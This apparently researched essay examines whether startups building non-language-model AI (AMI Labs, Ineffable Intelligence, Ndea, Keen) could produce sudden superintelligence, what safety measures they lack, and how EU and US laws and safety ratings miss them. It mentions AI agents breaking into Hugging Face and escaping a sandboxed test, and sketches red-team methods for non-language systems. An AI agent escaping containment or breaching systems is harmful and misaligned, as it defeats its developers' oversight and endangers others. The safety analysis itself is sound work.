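Byrnes thinks that a small group will find a far more efficient way of learning, and that turning an unimpressive system into a superhuman one will then take very little work. His evidence that such a method exists is the human brain. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same unmodified brain design, and the instructions for building it fit in a fairly small genome. A person can learn to run a restaurant or fly a drone without engineers preparing a special version of the brain.

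Byrnes thinks language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing, which contains the results of human thought. A system built on the new method would start with nothing, as AlphaZero did. It would attract little attention while it was worse than a language model at everything people pay for. To become useful at all, it would have to understand language and do original intellectual work, and he thinks a system that could do both would have overcome nearly every obstacle to superintelligence. Its developers could then make it larger, run it faster and copy it.

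He guesses that the remaining research would take between 0 and 30 person-years. A company the size of Ndea could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He thinks going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take at most two years, and might happen within a single training run. Neither would require the AI to improve itself, though self-improvement could shorten the time further.

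His estimate of the hardware is just as extreme. He expects training to need about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need

2 × 10²² / (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 23 days at full speed. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that. LeCun's fallback would also fail, because Byrnes expects the system to become superhuman while its developers are still experimenting with it, before they have decided whether to deploy anything.

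### Efficiency, hardware and missing ideas

| | Gradual progress requires that | A sudden jump requires that |
|---|---|---|
| Learning efficiency | Early versions learn far less efficiently than a brain, and take years to catch up | A version that works at all soon learns about as efficiently as a brain |
| Hardware | The first powerful systems need large data centres | A few widely available chips are enough |
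| Missing ideas | Many are missing, or each needs long refinement | Few are missing, and the last of them brings most of the ability |

Byrnes argues that anyone who expects gradual progress has to name something that would slow the last stage of development but still allow impressive results earlier. A commenter answers that an early version might be so inefficient that it needs 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and researchers would have to remove that waste bit by bit.

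Language models give some idea of how long this could take. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes three estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a given result has fallen, which range from about threefold to fourfold a year. If efficiency improves g times a year, a thousandfold improvement takes

ln(1000) / ln(g) years

which is 6.3 years for g = 3 and 5 years for g = 4. To do it in two years, researchers would need to improve efficiency about 32-fold each year. Meanwhile, a company could run the wasteful version on more chips. If it needed 1,000 times as much computing as Byrnes's final system, it would need about as much as GPT-4, which several companies can easily afford. So gradual progress could bring the first dangerous system years earlier than Byrnes's account does, but it would run in a large data centre where many people would know about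 it.

The past improvements may also have depended on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its small experiments accounted for a factor of less than 10, and other published innovations for another factor of less than 10, which leaves a factor of at least 220. MIT FutureTech, the group that did the work, attributes most of the gains to innovations that help more as the amount of computing grows. A group with ten chips would gain little from such innovations.

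In a note added to his essay in July 2026, Byrnes replies that language models improved this way because they rely so heavily on data and computing, and that a method modelled on the brain would not. Nobody can check this without the method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to how much remains.

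The companies' plans differ in how much hardware they seem to require. AMI Labs reports that its robot planners improve predictably with computing power, and Ineffable Intelligence is renting Nvidia's newest chips, so both appear to expect to need a lot of hardware. By contrast, Keen's Atari agent learns on a desktop computer, and Sutton's new company wants to build an agent that runs on 20 watts.

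The number of missing ideas is the hardest thing to judge. Carmack has guessed fewer than six. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that needing a new method does not by itself put AGI far away. It lists the landmark discoveries behind today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and written reasoning in 2024. The last three gaps are seven, five and two years, which looks like acceleration, although anyone who makes such a list remembers recent steps better than old ones. The list still supports the post's main point, that a large change in what AI can do may need only one or two more discoveries.

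### Hours of training and decades of research

None of the startups has shown a system near the frontier. Their best public results are a simulated robot in a maze, a planner that fails at more than half of its long tasks, and an agent that plays Atari. These results are reassuring about the present but don't show much about how much warning there will be. If progress is gradual, the companies are many years from anything dangerous, and we should see weak results like these. But Byrnes expects the crucial method to look just as obscure shortly before it succeeds.

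AlphaZero is the best example of a system that passed quickly through the human range. Silver's team reported that it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours of training, and the best program for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, after about two. But it used about 5,000 specialised chips to generate its practice games. One chip would have needed more than two years to do four hours of that work, so a developer with only a few chips could not have trained AlphaZero that quickly.

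The commenter looked at how AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor, improved during a training run. Between hours 15 and 40, its rating rose from about 2,400, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player, to about 4,000, somewhat above the best. The earlier version would win about one game in 10,000 against the later one. A developer who tested the program once a day would have seen a strong human-level player one day and a superhuman one the next.

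From this curve, the commenter estimates that a program needs 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one. That could happen quickly, because a company that had trained the skilled version on 1 percent of its chips could get a hundredfold increase by using all of them. But the commenter expects slower gains outside games, of about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in computing. Going from skilled to strongly superhuman is a gain of 5.5 standard deviations, which at that rate would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing.

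Game programs developed over decades, much longer than a training run takes. Chess programs played in amateur tournaments in the 1960s but did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997. AlphaZero came 20 years later, after its designers had built several versions of AlphaGo.

AlphaZero is good evidence that a finished method can go from human to superhuman level in a day, at least where a simulator is perfect and winning is easy to define. It is much weaker evidence that the first working version of a new method will do the same. Ineffable, which wants to extend this kind of learning, should therefore pause training often and test the agent each time. Testing only the fully trained agent could miss the whole period in which it was capable enough to study but still too weak to be dangerous.

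### The Riemann hypothesis

The founders' safety views matter most if language models stall before reaching AGI and one of the startups builds it instead. This outcome looked more plausible in 2025 than it does now.

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to explain how a simple idea could escape everyone for a long time. Nobody had solved it, even though doing so would have brought a million dollars and lasting fame. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), asked whether an AI proof of it was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not".

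In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt by its language model, Claude, to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

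This disproves the claim that language models can only repeat what people already know, but it does not show that they can do such work alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the proof needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that no one has yet learned a general lesson about mathematics from it. Alpöge guided the approach, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

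Claude had much less expert help with its August result. In *Q* (2026), the AI evaluator METR quotes an account in which an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician gave Claude the problem and left the mathematical choices to it. METR cautions that people can still contribute expertise through the choice of problem, the model's training and the checking of the answer.

Other measurements do not suggest a stall either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability, driven by models that reason before they answer.

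Some of the founders' doubts hold up better than others. Silver was right that a system needs something besides human writing to go beyond what people know. A proof checker provides this because it can confirm a result that no human has judged, and developers already train language models with automatic checks. But Claude started from human text, so the proof weakens Silver's case for doing without such text. Byrnes's prediction that language models will never found and run a large company without human help is still untested, since Alpöge was there to keep the project on track.

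The proof also came with little warning. Claude went from failure to success in just over three months, and the week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035, according to a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes. They were wrong by nine years about this particular achievement even though thousands of people study and test language models, and the models' general progress has been fairly easy to follow. Forecasters would probably do worse with a method that only a few people were watching.

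### LeCun's reply about the physical world

LeCun had already made an exception for mathematics and software before the proof appeared. At a conference in Paris in July, he accepted that language models handle sequences of symbols well, and argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than a chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina reported. His usual calculation gives a four-year-old about 16,000 waking hours, with about two million bytes a second reaching the brain from the eyes:

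16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

He compares the data a child takes in over four years with the text used to train a large language model. The amounts are similar, though one person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read the text. Much of what the child sees is repetitive, so the number of bytes overstates how much there is to learn. Still, the child has learned to pour juice and climb stairs from those four years of experience.

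Success in mathematics is weak evidence that a system would succeed in a kitchen. A proof is a sequence of exact symbols, and a computer can check with certainty whether each step is valid. A robot pouring juice has to deal with continuous movement, a blurred camera image and liquid that splashes differently each time, and no program can verify in advance that the juice will land in the cup. The robot also has to practise in real time or in an imperfect simulator, whereas a language model can try thousands of proofs at once.

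Byrnes points out that a person can take the controls of an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot and improve quickly within a few hours. The robot's body is therefore already good enough for many jobs, which suggests that the missing part is a good enough learner. AMI has not supplied one yet. The maze and LeWAM results compare JEPA systems only with other JEPA systems, so they cannot show whether language models would do worse. Google DeepMind has been building robot controllers on its Gemini models since 2025, and LeCun's rivals may learn to handle physical data by extending the method he rejects.

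Even if he is right about robots, a system does not need a body to be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked entirely with code. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should work for anything developers can definitely test, which includes making better AI. Byrnes expected language models to help find a new learning method only as ordinary research tools, much as Google Search does. That is harder to believe now that a language model has helped settle a problem he had given as an example of one that might resist years of effort. No test can check a learning method perfectly, but researchers can train a small system with each candidate and measure the result. If a language model finds the better method this way, the model will probably belong to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

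### How much the startups' views matter

If language models keep improving until they reach AGI, the safety decisions of the companies building them will matter far more than the startups' decisions. The startups' founders would still have some influence. LeCun argues publicly against slowing AI development, and a large laboratory could adopt AMI's planner or Keen's solution to forgetting.

If language models stall and the new methods progress gradually, the founders' current views on safety don't matter much. They could change their minds once they have a working system, as Carmack intends to, and outsiders could judge them by how they test it.

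The four companies' present views would matter most if language models stalled and a new method then succeeded suddenly. The people running the experiment would have only the precautions they had already prepared. They might not work at any of the four companies, since Byrnes thinks progress toward AGI comes from researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results. He also complains that nearly everyone he knows of who is seeking a more powerful method describes the work in words that suggest safety, such as "controllability". He thinks these researchers are sincere but mistaken, and that people worried about language models may support them for the wrong reason.

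The properties the founders seek in their methods also make a sudden jump in capability more likely. Chollet wants a system that learns from very little experience, Carmack thinks a short program is enough, and Silver wants an agent whose training data never runs out. If they succeed, they will have something close to the efficient learner that Byrnes fears, so they need a separate reason to expect it to arrive slowly. Carmack's reason is the cost of hardware, but that reason would no longer hold if the method were as efficient as a brain.

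Gradual progress still seems more likely, because new methods usually waste computing power at first and nobody has demonstrated an efficient one. But it could still be faster than it was for airliners, LeCun's example, which developed over decades. The commenter who defends the gradual view expects more than a year between an AI that automates much of AI research and a superintelligence that someone can train on a gaming card, but doesn't say how much more.

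Several observations would change these estimates:

- **A sudden jump would become more likely** if an agent learned unfamiliar games as quickly as a person, on a few chips, and the same program then learned unrelated skills without being redesigned. It would also become more likely if abilities outside games rose from poor to expert within one training run.
- **Gradual progress would become more likely** if the new systems kept improving smoothly with more computing, worked best in combination with language models, and earned money while they were still clearly limited.
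- **A stall in language models would become more likely** if Epoch AI's measures flattened for a year or two despite larger training runs, or if robots controlled by such models still failed at unfamiliar household jobs after much more practice.
- **The startups' premise would be close to refuted** if a language model ran a large business for years without help, or learned new physical tasks in a few hours.

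Outsiders can make these observations only if the companies publish results while their systems are still weak. Forecasters expect nothing public from Ineffable until about February 2028. If its method began to work well early in 2027, more than half of Byrnes's two years could pass before anyone outside the company knew.

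## What the companies have done about safety so far

If one of the new methods suddenly succeeded, AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Ndea would have few visible precautions in place. A search in early December 2026 found no safety framework, outside safety test or employee with a safety role at any of the three. The search did not cover Keen Technologies' website or job pages, so Keen's practices remain unclear.

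### What larger companies publish

A safety framework is a set of rules that a company publishes about which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

In most of the frameworks, the company picks an ability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for how much is too much. It tests for that ability, usually before release and often during training. It promises that if a model reaches the threshold, it will guard the model's parameters against theft and restrict what users can do with the model. Nine of the twelve companies also say when they would halt a release, and eight say when they would halt development.

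None of the four startups is on METR's list. For AMI and Ineffable, their absence means very little, because AMI began that month and Ineffable had not yet raised its money. But LeCun came from Meta, and Silver and four of his cofounders came from Google DeepMind, so they have seen such rules at work and would not have to invent them.

### AMI Labs

AMI uses the word "safe" more than the other three companies do. Its home page lists seven team members and describes none of them as responsible for safety. In late November the company had seven open posts, according to Fast AI Jobs' *AMI Scientist*. The listing names six of them, including a research engineer, a 3D vision specialist and an office manager in Montreal, and none of the six is for safety.

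In March, AMI posted an advert for scientists, reproduced in Jobera's *AMI Scientist*, that lists five research areas: learning from video, designing architectures, preparing video data, planning, and evaluating how well world models understand, predict and plan.

The people who measure prediction errors could easily extend their evaluation work into safety research by also checking the predictions that guardrails depend on. AMI would then have evidence for its claim that its systems will be controllable.

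### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company is trying to build superintelligence, but as far as outsiders can tell, none of its executives is in charge of safety. According to Kahn, Silver added six cofounders. Oh and Czarnecki run reinforcement learning and the science team, Alexandre Laterre runs research engineering, Lasse Espeholt handles computing and engineering strategy, and Heather Gorham works on computing, fundraising and operations. Chris Apps leads "mission acceleration", which probably resembles the project management he did at DeepMind.

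In November, Ineffable was advertising three jobs, in research, platform and simulated universes, according to Fast AI Jobs. The person hired for simulated universes might build the kind of world in which Silver wants to watch how agents treat one another. All three jobs have the same general title, "Member of Technical Staff", so a new employee could work on safety without outsiders knowing.

Ineffable is a private limited company, the ordinary British form for a business that can pay profits to its shareholders. CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, which copies data from the company register, shows that in spring 2026 one person living in Britain, presumably Silver, controlled at least 75 percent of it. Under British law, someone with 75 percent of the votes can normally rewrite a company's articles, its governing rules. If Silver still has that share after the April fundraising,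 he could add a limit on profits or a duty to put safety first, unless he has given his investors a veto. His pledge to donate his own proceeds places no such duty on the company.

The British government could have asked for safeguards when it invested in Ineffable. *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, its 27 April press release announcing the investment, mentions no safety condition or outside test, though the government may have set conditions in private. The release praises the state's Sovereign AI fund for "cutting through the red tape". The fund usually invests between £1 million and £10 million, and even £10 million would be only about 1 percent of what Ineffable raised. But Sovereign AI also offers the company help with visas and access to Britain's largest AI supercomputers, which gives the government more influence than its money does.

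### Ndea and Keen

Ndea's Y Combinator profile contains no safety policy, but companies do not normally publish one in a short entry in an investor's directory.

Keen has published more about its robot than about its safety rules. The safety mechanism in its *Physical Atari* paper protects the robot's motors, and any team building a robot might add a similar one.

### The record in December 2026

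The table shows the results of the search. For AMI, the search covered the company's website and job listings. For Ineffable, it covered job listings, register data, news reports and investor announcements. For Ndea, it covered only the Y Combinator profile. "None found" means that the sources searched contained nothing relevant, and "not searched" means that nobody looked.

| | AMI Labs | Ineffable Intelligence | Ndea | Keen Technologies |
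|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None found | None found | None found | Not on METR's 2025 list; otherwise not searched |
| Named safety staff | None found | None among its seven named leaders | None found | Not searched |
| Open safety posts | None among the six named | None among three | Not searched | Not searched |
| Published safety research | Not searched | No papers on any subject when FutureSearch checked | Not searched | Not searched |
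| Policy on releasing code or models | Promises open publications and open source; no limits found | None found | None found | Not searched |
| Legal form that limits profit | Not searched | Private limited company; articles not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Channel for staff concerns | None found | None found | None found | Not searched |
| Outside safety test | None found | None found | None found | Not searched |
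| Latest source | Website, June 2026; jobs, November 2026 | November 2026 | June 2026 | *Physical Atari*, 2026 |

"None found" is stronger evidence that a measure doesn't exist for some items than for others. A safety framework is a public promise, so if AMI's website does not contain one, AMI probably had not made one by June. A channel for staff concerns may appear only in an employee handbook, where a public search would miss it. Outside tests fall in between, because a company would want to announce a good result but might not disclose a bad one.

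The companies could correct most of this table in an afternoon if each published a web page stating who is responsible for safety, how employees can raise a concern and whether anyone outside the company has examined its systems.

### AMI's openness and its secrets

AMI's launch notice of 10 March 2026 does not mention open research. In its scientist advert, posted nine days later, AMI asked for a record of publications or major model releases, and for experience running open-source projects. By June, AMI was saying on its home page that it would work with academic researchers "via open publications and open source".

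In September TechCrunch reported that world-model companies were keeping a lot of secrets, and AMI's Michael Rabbat declined to discuss the company's product plans. AMI had promised openness only about its research, and it has kept that promise reasonably well by releasing H-JEPA in October, though the study by LeCun and Balestriero that Cadot reported may not be AMI's own work.

Secrecy about research is a greater safety concern at this stage than secrecy about product plans, because outsiders cannot criticise a method they know nothing about. Byrnes could criticise LeCun's intrinsic cost because LeCun had described it in a paper. A company that hides its plans for a factory controller is mostly hiding them from competitors. That changes once it tries the controller in a real factory, because the people working beside the machine need to know what it can do and how it might fail.

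Ineffable confirmed the six cofounders but declined to say more. Their appointments became visible because they had updated their LinkedIn profiles, according to *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026).

Openness also carries a risk, particularly for LeCun's design. If AMI published the whole system, anyone who downloaded it could delete a guardrail as easily as AMI's engineers could adjust one, and AMI could not recall the copies. This is harmless for a simulated robot in a maze but would be a serious problem for a planner that could run a chemical plant.

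AMI has not said which abilities, if any, would make it stop publishing its models. Eleven of the twelve companies on METR's list promise to protect their models' parameters, but that promise does not help with a model whose parameters are already public. Meta has published the parameters of many of its models and still has a framework, in which it says it will stop developing a model that reaches its "critical" level of risk if it cannot reduce the danger. AMI could adopt a similar rule and continue to publish all its current work.

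### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, cofounded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Kahn counts it with Ineffable among the "neolabs", a recent generation of companies working on advanced AI. Its name promises more than any of the four startups does, yet it was not among the twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. By then it was a year and a half old, so the omission says more about it than the same omission says about AMI. (The search did not cover Safe Superintelligence's own publications either.)

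A company that sincerely worries about superintelligence may have a good reason to publish little, because less careful competitors could use any powerful method it described. This might apply to Ineffable, whose method could be valuable to every large laboratory. That is a reason to keep the method secret, but a company can still publish its safety rules without revealing how its system learns. For example, it can say that nobody will connect an agent to the internet until an outside group has tested it.

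The comparison also shows that outsiders can learn little about a company's practices from its founder's concern about safety. Sutskever put safety in his company's name, whereas Carmack called safety work premature, but neither company has published rules that outsiders could check its conduct against. Of the two, Keen has described at least one working system in a form that others can reproduce.

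### "Nothing to test yet"

The companies' best defence is that they have almost nothing to test. As Constantin noted, Ineffable was ten months old in September and had no product. Keen's agent moves a joystick, and AMI's simulated robot walks through a maze.

The usual tests would not suit these systems. METR found that the frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A test that asks a language model how to grow a virus cannot be given to a robot that navigates mazes. The startups would have to design new tests for machines they have not built yet, and might prepare for the wrong dangers, which is Carmack's argument for waiting.

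Hiring for safety is also a bigger commitment for a small company. One full-time safety researcher would make up nearly 7 percent of Ndea's staff. If that person cost $1 million a year, one year's salary would use up 5 percent of Keen's initial $20 million. For AMI and Ineffable, it would be about a thousandth of what each has raised, so lack of money would not be a good reason for either to go without one.

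The defence explains the lack of outside tests well, and the lack of safety staff at the smaller companies fairly well. It doesn't explain the lack of a safety framework, because a company can write one before it has anything dangerous. Magic, a startup that develops coding models, has done so. Its policy names four threats, including cyberattacks and AI that copies itself, and describes roughly how capable a model would have to be for each threat to require strong protection. Magic promises to work out detailed tests with experts before it deploys its frontier coding models. Ineffable could make a similar promise about its first agent that acts outside a simulator.

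This defence should stop applying before a company launches a product. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its "critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. The Hugging Face break-in also showed that a system can do damage while its developers still intend to keep it in a sandbox.

The defence would stop working at a different point for each company:

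- **AMI Labs:** when its planner moves a real machine within reach of people outside the research team, or when it publishes a model that others could use to control such a machine.
- **Ineffable Intelligence:** when an agent can reach the internet, or when the company uses one to improve its own learning method. Oh has already used AI to discover learning algorithms, so the second could happen before any agent has learned to speak.
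- **Ndea:** when its system writes programs that can open files or send messages, and a computer runs them before a person has read them.
- **Keen Technologies:** when an agent learns an unfamiliar game about as quickly as a person and remembers the old ones. Carmack would start to discuss safety at the toddler stage, but by then Keen would already have solved the problems that keep its present agents harmless.

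Each company needs to have its tests ready before it reaches that point, and designing and checking them takes time. A company that waits until it has a product could start far too late. When Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, he planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so until then the company could truthfully have said that it had no product to test. He later came to favour releasing AI in stages.

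## Which laws, ratings and tests reach these companies

A company with no product can avoid most outside scrutiny, because lawmakers and rating organisations mostly choose which AI developers to cover based on how much computing they use, how much they earn and what they release. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the four startups yet has to follow the special rules for advanced AI in Europe or the United States.

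Ordinary law still applies to these companies. If a robot arm running AMI's planner broke a factory worker's wrist, the rules on workplace safety and defective products would apply as they do to any other machine. But legislators did not write those rules for a system that might be dangerous in the laboratory, before anyone sells it.

### Europe: what the model can generate

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Act defines these models by their "significant generality" and their ability to do many tasks competently. Nobody can measure generality directly, so the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a simpler indication. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. *EU Commission* (2025),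 the law firm Orrick's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier draft, shows that the Commission first proposed 10²².

A JEPA model produces numerical summaries and a planner produces motor commands, which are neither language nor pictures. A world model that could run a factory might not meet the criterion, even though one that creates video game scenes from a written description would.

The criterion is only a guide, however. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a model can count as general-purpose without meeting it, or meet it and not count, depending on how general the model is. The guidelines give weather models as an example of models that are probably too narrow. A JEPA model of a single chemical plant is similar, since it predicts how one physical system will change. A model that could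 control any robot in any building would be hard to call narrow, and the Commission could decide that the rules cover it.

The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", a class that generally begins at 10²⁵ operations, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission includes loss of control over the model among these risks. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, and must notify the Commission while still developing the model. This part of the Act would suit Ineffable best, but it applies only to models that count as general-purpose.

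The research exemptions matter more at present. The Act does not cover models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, and it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The second exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so AMI could lose it by testing a robot in a working hospital. Ineffable is British, so the Act would normally apply to it only once it offered something in the EU.

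These exemptions protect university research and save companies from filling in forms about every experiment. They work well if the danger begins when customers get the model, but less well for agents that might escape from a test, as OpenAI's did.

The Act also has rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in medical devices and in the safety components of machines. These rules depend on what the product does, so they apply whether or not the system can generate text. AMI wants to work in healthcare and industrial control, so it will probably be subject to these rules long before the ones for general-purpose models.

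### Three American states: how much computing and revenue

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers a "foundation model", defined as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It is also a "frontier model" if its training, including any later reinforcement learning, used more than 10²⁶ operations. A model does not have to produce text to meet either definition.

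A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, provided it has used or intends to use that much computing. It then has to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and each time it releases a model, it has to publish basic facts about it.

Stricter duties apply to a "large" frontier developer, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a safety framework. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. This reporting duty best fits a company that uses its models only internally, but a company that sells nothing will rarely have that much revenue.

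New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, but the final version follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act would therefore not cover a company that trains and keeps its model in London.

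Illinois has passed the strictest of the three state laws, SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which also takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, large developers will have to publish a framework and pay an independent auditor to check each year whether they comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But Illinois uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as the other two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard. If so, companies below the thresholds can expect the same exemption almost everywhere in the country.

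A well-funded startup could cross the computing threshold if it wanted to. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would need

10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 28 million hours

If chips cost $2.50 an hour to rent and run at 40 percent of full speed, the bill would be about $174 million, or roughly a sixth of what Ineffable has raised. Even then, Silver's lawyers could argue about the law's wording. Californian law does not specify whether the training data a superlearner makes in a simulator is a "broad data set", or whether the operations that run the simulator count towards the total. Counting them could make a large difference, since AlphaZero needed about 5,000 chips just to generate its practice games.

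### One company and six thresholds

A hypothetical company has trained a world model, mostly on video, using 10²⁴ operations. A thousand of the chips described above, running at full speed, could do this training in 12 days. The model controls a robot arm and produces no text. The company has no revenue and has not released anything.

| Rule | Threshold | The imagined company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
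| EU general-purpose criterion, computing | More than 10²³ operations | Ten times the threshold | Met |
| EU general-purpose criterion, output | Language, or images or video made from text | Summaries and motor commands | Not met |
| EU systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | A tenth of the threshold | Not met |
| EU exemption for work before release | Model not yet on the market | Nothing released | Exempt |
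| Frontier model in California, New York and Illinois | More than 10²⁶ operations | A hundredth of the threshold | Not met |
| Large developer in the same states | Revenue above $500 million | No revenue | Not met |

Making the model easier to inspect could bring it under more regulation. Suppose the company's engineers add a network that translates the model's predictions into sentences so that people can check them, as Roman Leventov suggested for LeCun's design. The model would then generate language and meet both halves of the European criterion, so the general-purpose rules would probably apply once it went on sale. This is unlikely to deter many companies, because the duties for a model of this size mainly concern documentation and copyright, but it shows that the criterion is only loosely related to danger.

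If the company instead trained its next model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it could become a frontier developer under the state laws. It would have to report serious incidents but would not need a safety framework or an auditor. Because the revenue test counts affiliates, the company would need both if a corporation with large sales bought it, even though the purchase itself would not change how dangerous the model is.

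The system that Steven Byrnes fears would need about 2 × 10²² operations, which is a fifth of the lowest European threshold and one five-thousandth of the American one.

### Computing thresholds miss language models too

Language-model companies can also stay below the American computing threshold. Training GPT-4 took only about a fifth of that amount, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. At the slowest rate of improvement that Byrnes quotes, about threefold a year, a developer could match a model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today with about 7 × 10²⁵ a year later. That is below the threshold, so the newer model would not count as a frontier model.

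This weakness also applies to companies that build language models, but it is more extreme for the startups because several of them are looking for a method that needs far less data or hardware.

Lawmakers had good reasons for choosing computing power as the threshold. A developer can calculate it before training a model but may learn what the model can do only afterwards. Outsiders can estimate it from the chips a company rents. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that this could require new legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, considering whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Any new threshold would still need a legislative vote.

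### The AI Safety Index and its selection rule

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, and seven outside experts did the grading. Anthropic came first with a C+ and the French company Mistral came last with an F. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

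None of the four startups is in the index. The Future of Life Institute mainly chooses companies that have deployed the most capable models, or that did so in the past and are still investing in new ones. For this edition it used April rankings from Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare the answers of different chatbots, and evidence of continued investment. It also includes at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. A robot planner doesn't produce the kind of answers Arena compares, so AMI would not qualify on Arena however good its work became.

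The Chinese company DeepSeek was outside the top ten in April, but the institute made an exception and kept it for one more edition because of its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research". If such investment were enough to admit a newcomer, Ineffable could enter the next edition.

More than half of the indicators would apply to a company without a chatbot. The table gives a rough count for one that has not released anything.

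| Would the indicator apply? | Number | Which indicators |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 21 | All 12 on safety frameworks, governance and existential safety; safety incidents; military use; seven on information sharing, such as openness about extreme risks and positions on AI laws |
| With a new test or in a different form | 9 | All six on risk assessment; protection against tampering with a model; user privacy; a published account of how the system should behave |
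| No | 7 | Four sets of benchmarks for language models; watermarking; publishing a chatbot's standing instructions; the EU's code for general-purpose models |

One of the 21 records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Silver's company, Ineffable, could hardly sign the statement without changing its mission.

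The institute could reasonably leave the startups out of its ratings. The experts grade against absolute standards, so AMI might get an F for having no safety framework, the same grade as xAI, which has a widely used chatbot. Readers could easily conclude that the two companies were equally dangerous. The institute could avoid this by listing companies without products separately and reporting what they have done, with no overall grade.

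The evidence would also be thin. The index relies mostly on public documents, and the institute admits that it often cannot tell poor safety from poor disclosure. It sends companies a survey to fill the gaps, and five of the nine answered. A survey would be even more useful for Ineffable or Keen, because they publish so little, and a refusal to answer would at least be on record. Other raters have the same difficulty. SaferAI, a nonprofit, ranks companies by their published safety frameworks, so it has nothing to examine at a company that hasn't written one.

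### Tests for systems that cannot read

If Ineffable asked an outside laboratory to test its first agent, most of the laboratory's current methods would be useless, because they involve giving a system written instructions or reading what it writes.

| Test of a language model | Possible replacement |
|---|---|
| Ask it how to make a weapon | Set a dangerous outcome as the goal in a simulator and see whether the system finds a plan that reaches it |
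| Use cleverly worded requests to get round its rules | Search for camera images or sensor readings that make a harmful plan look good to it |
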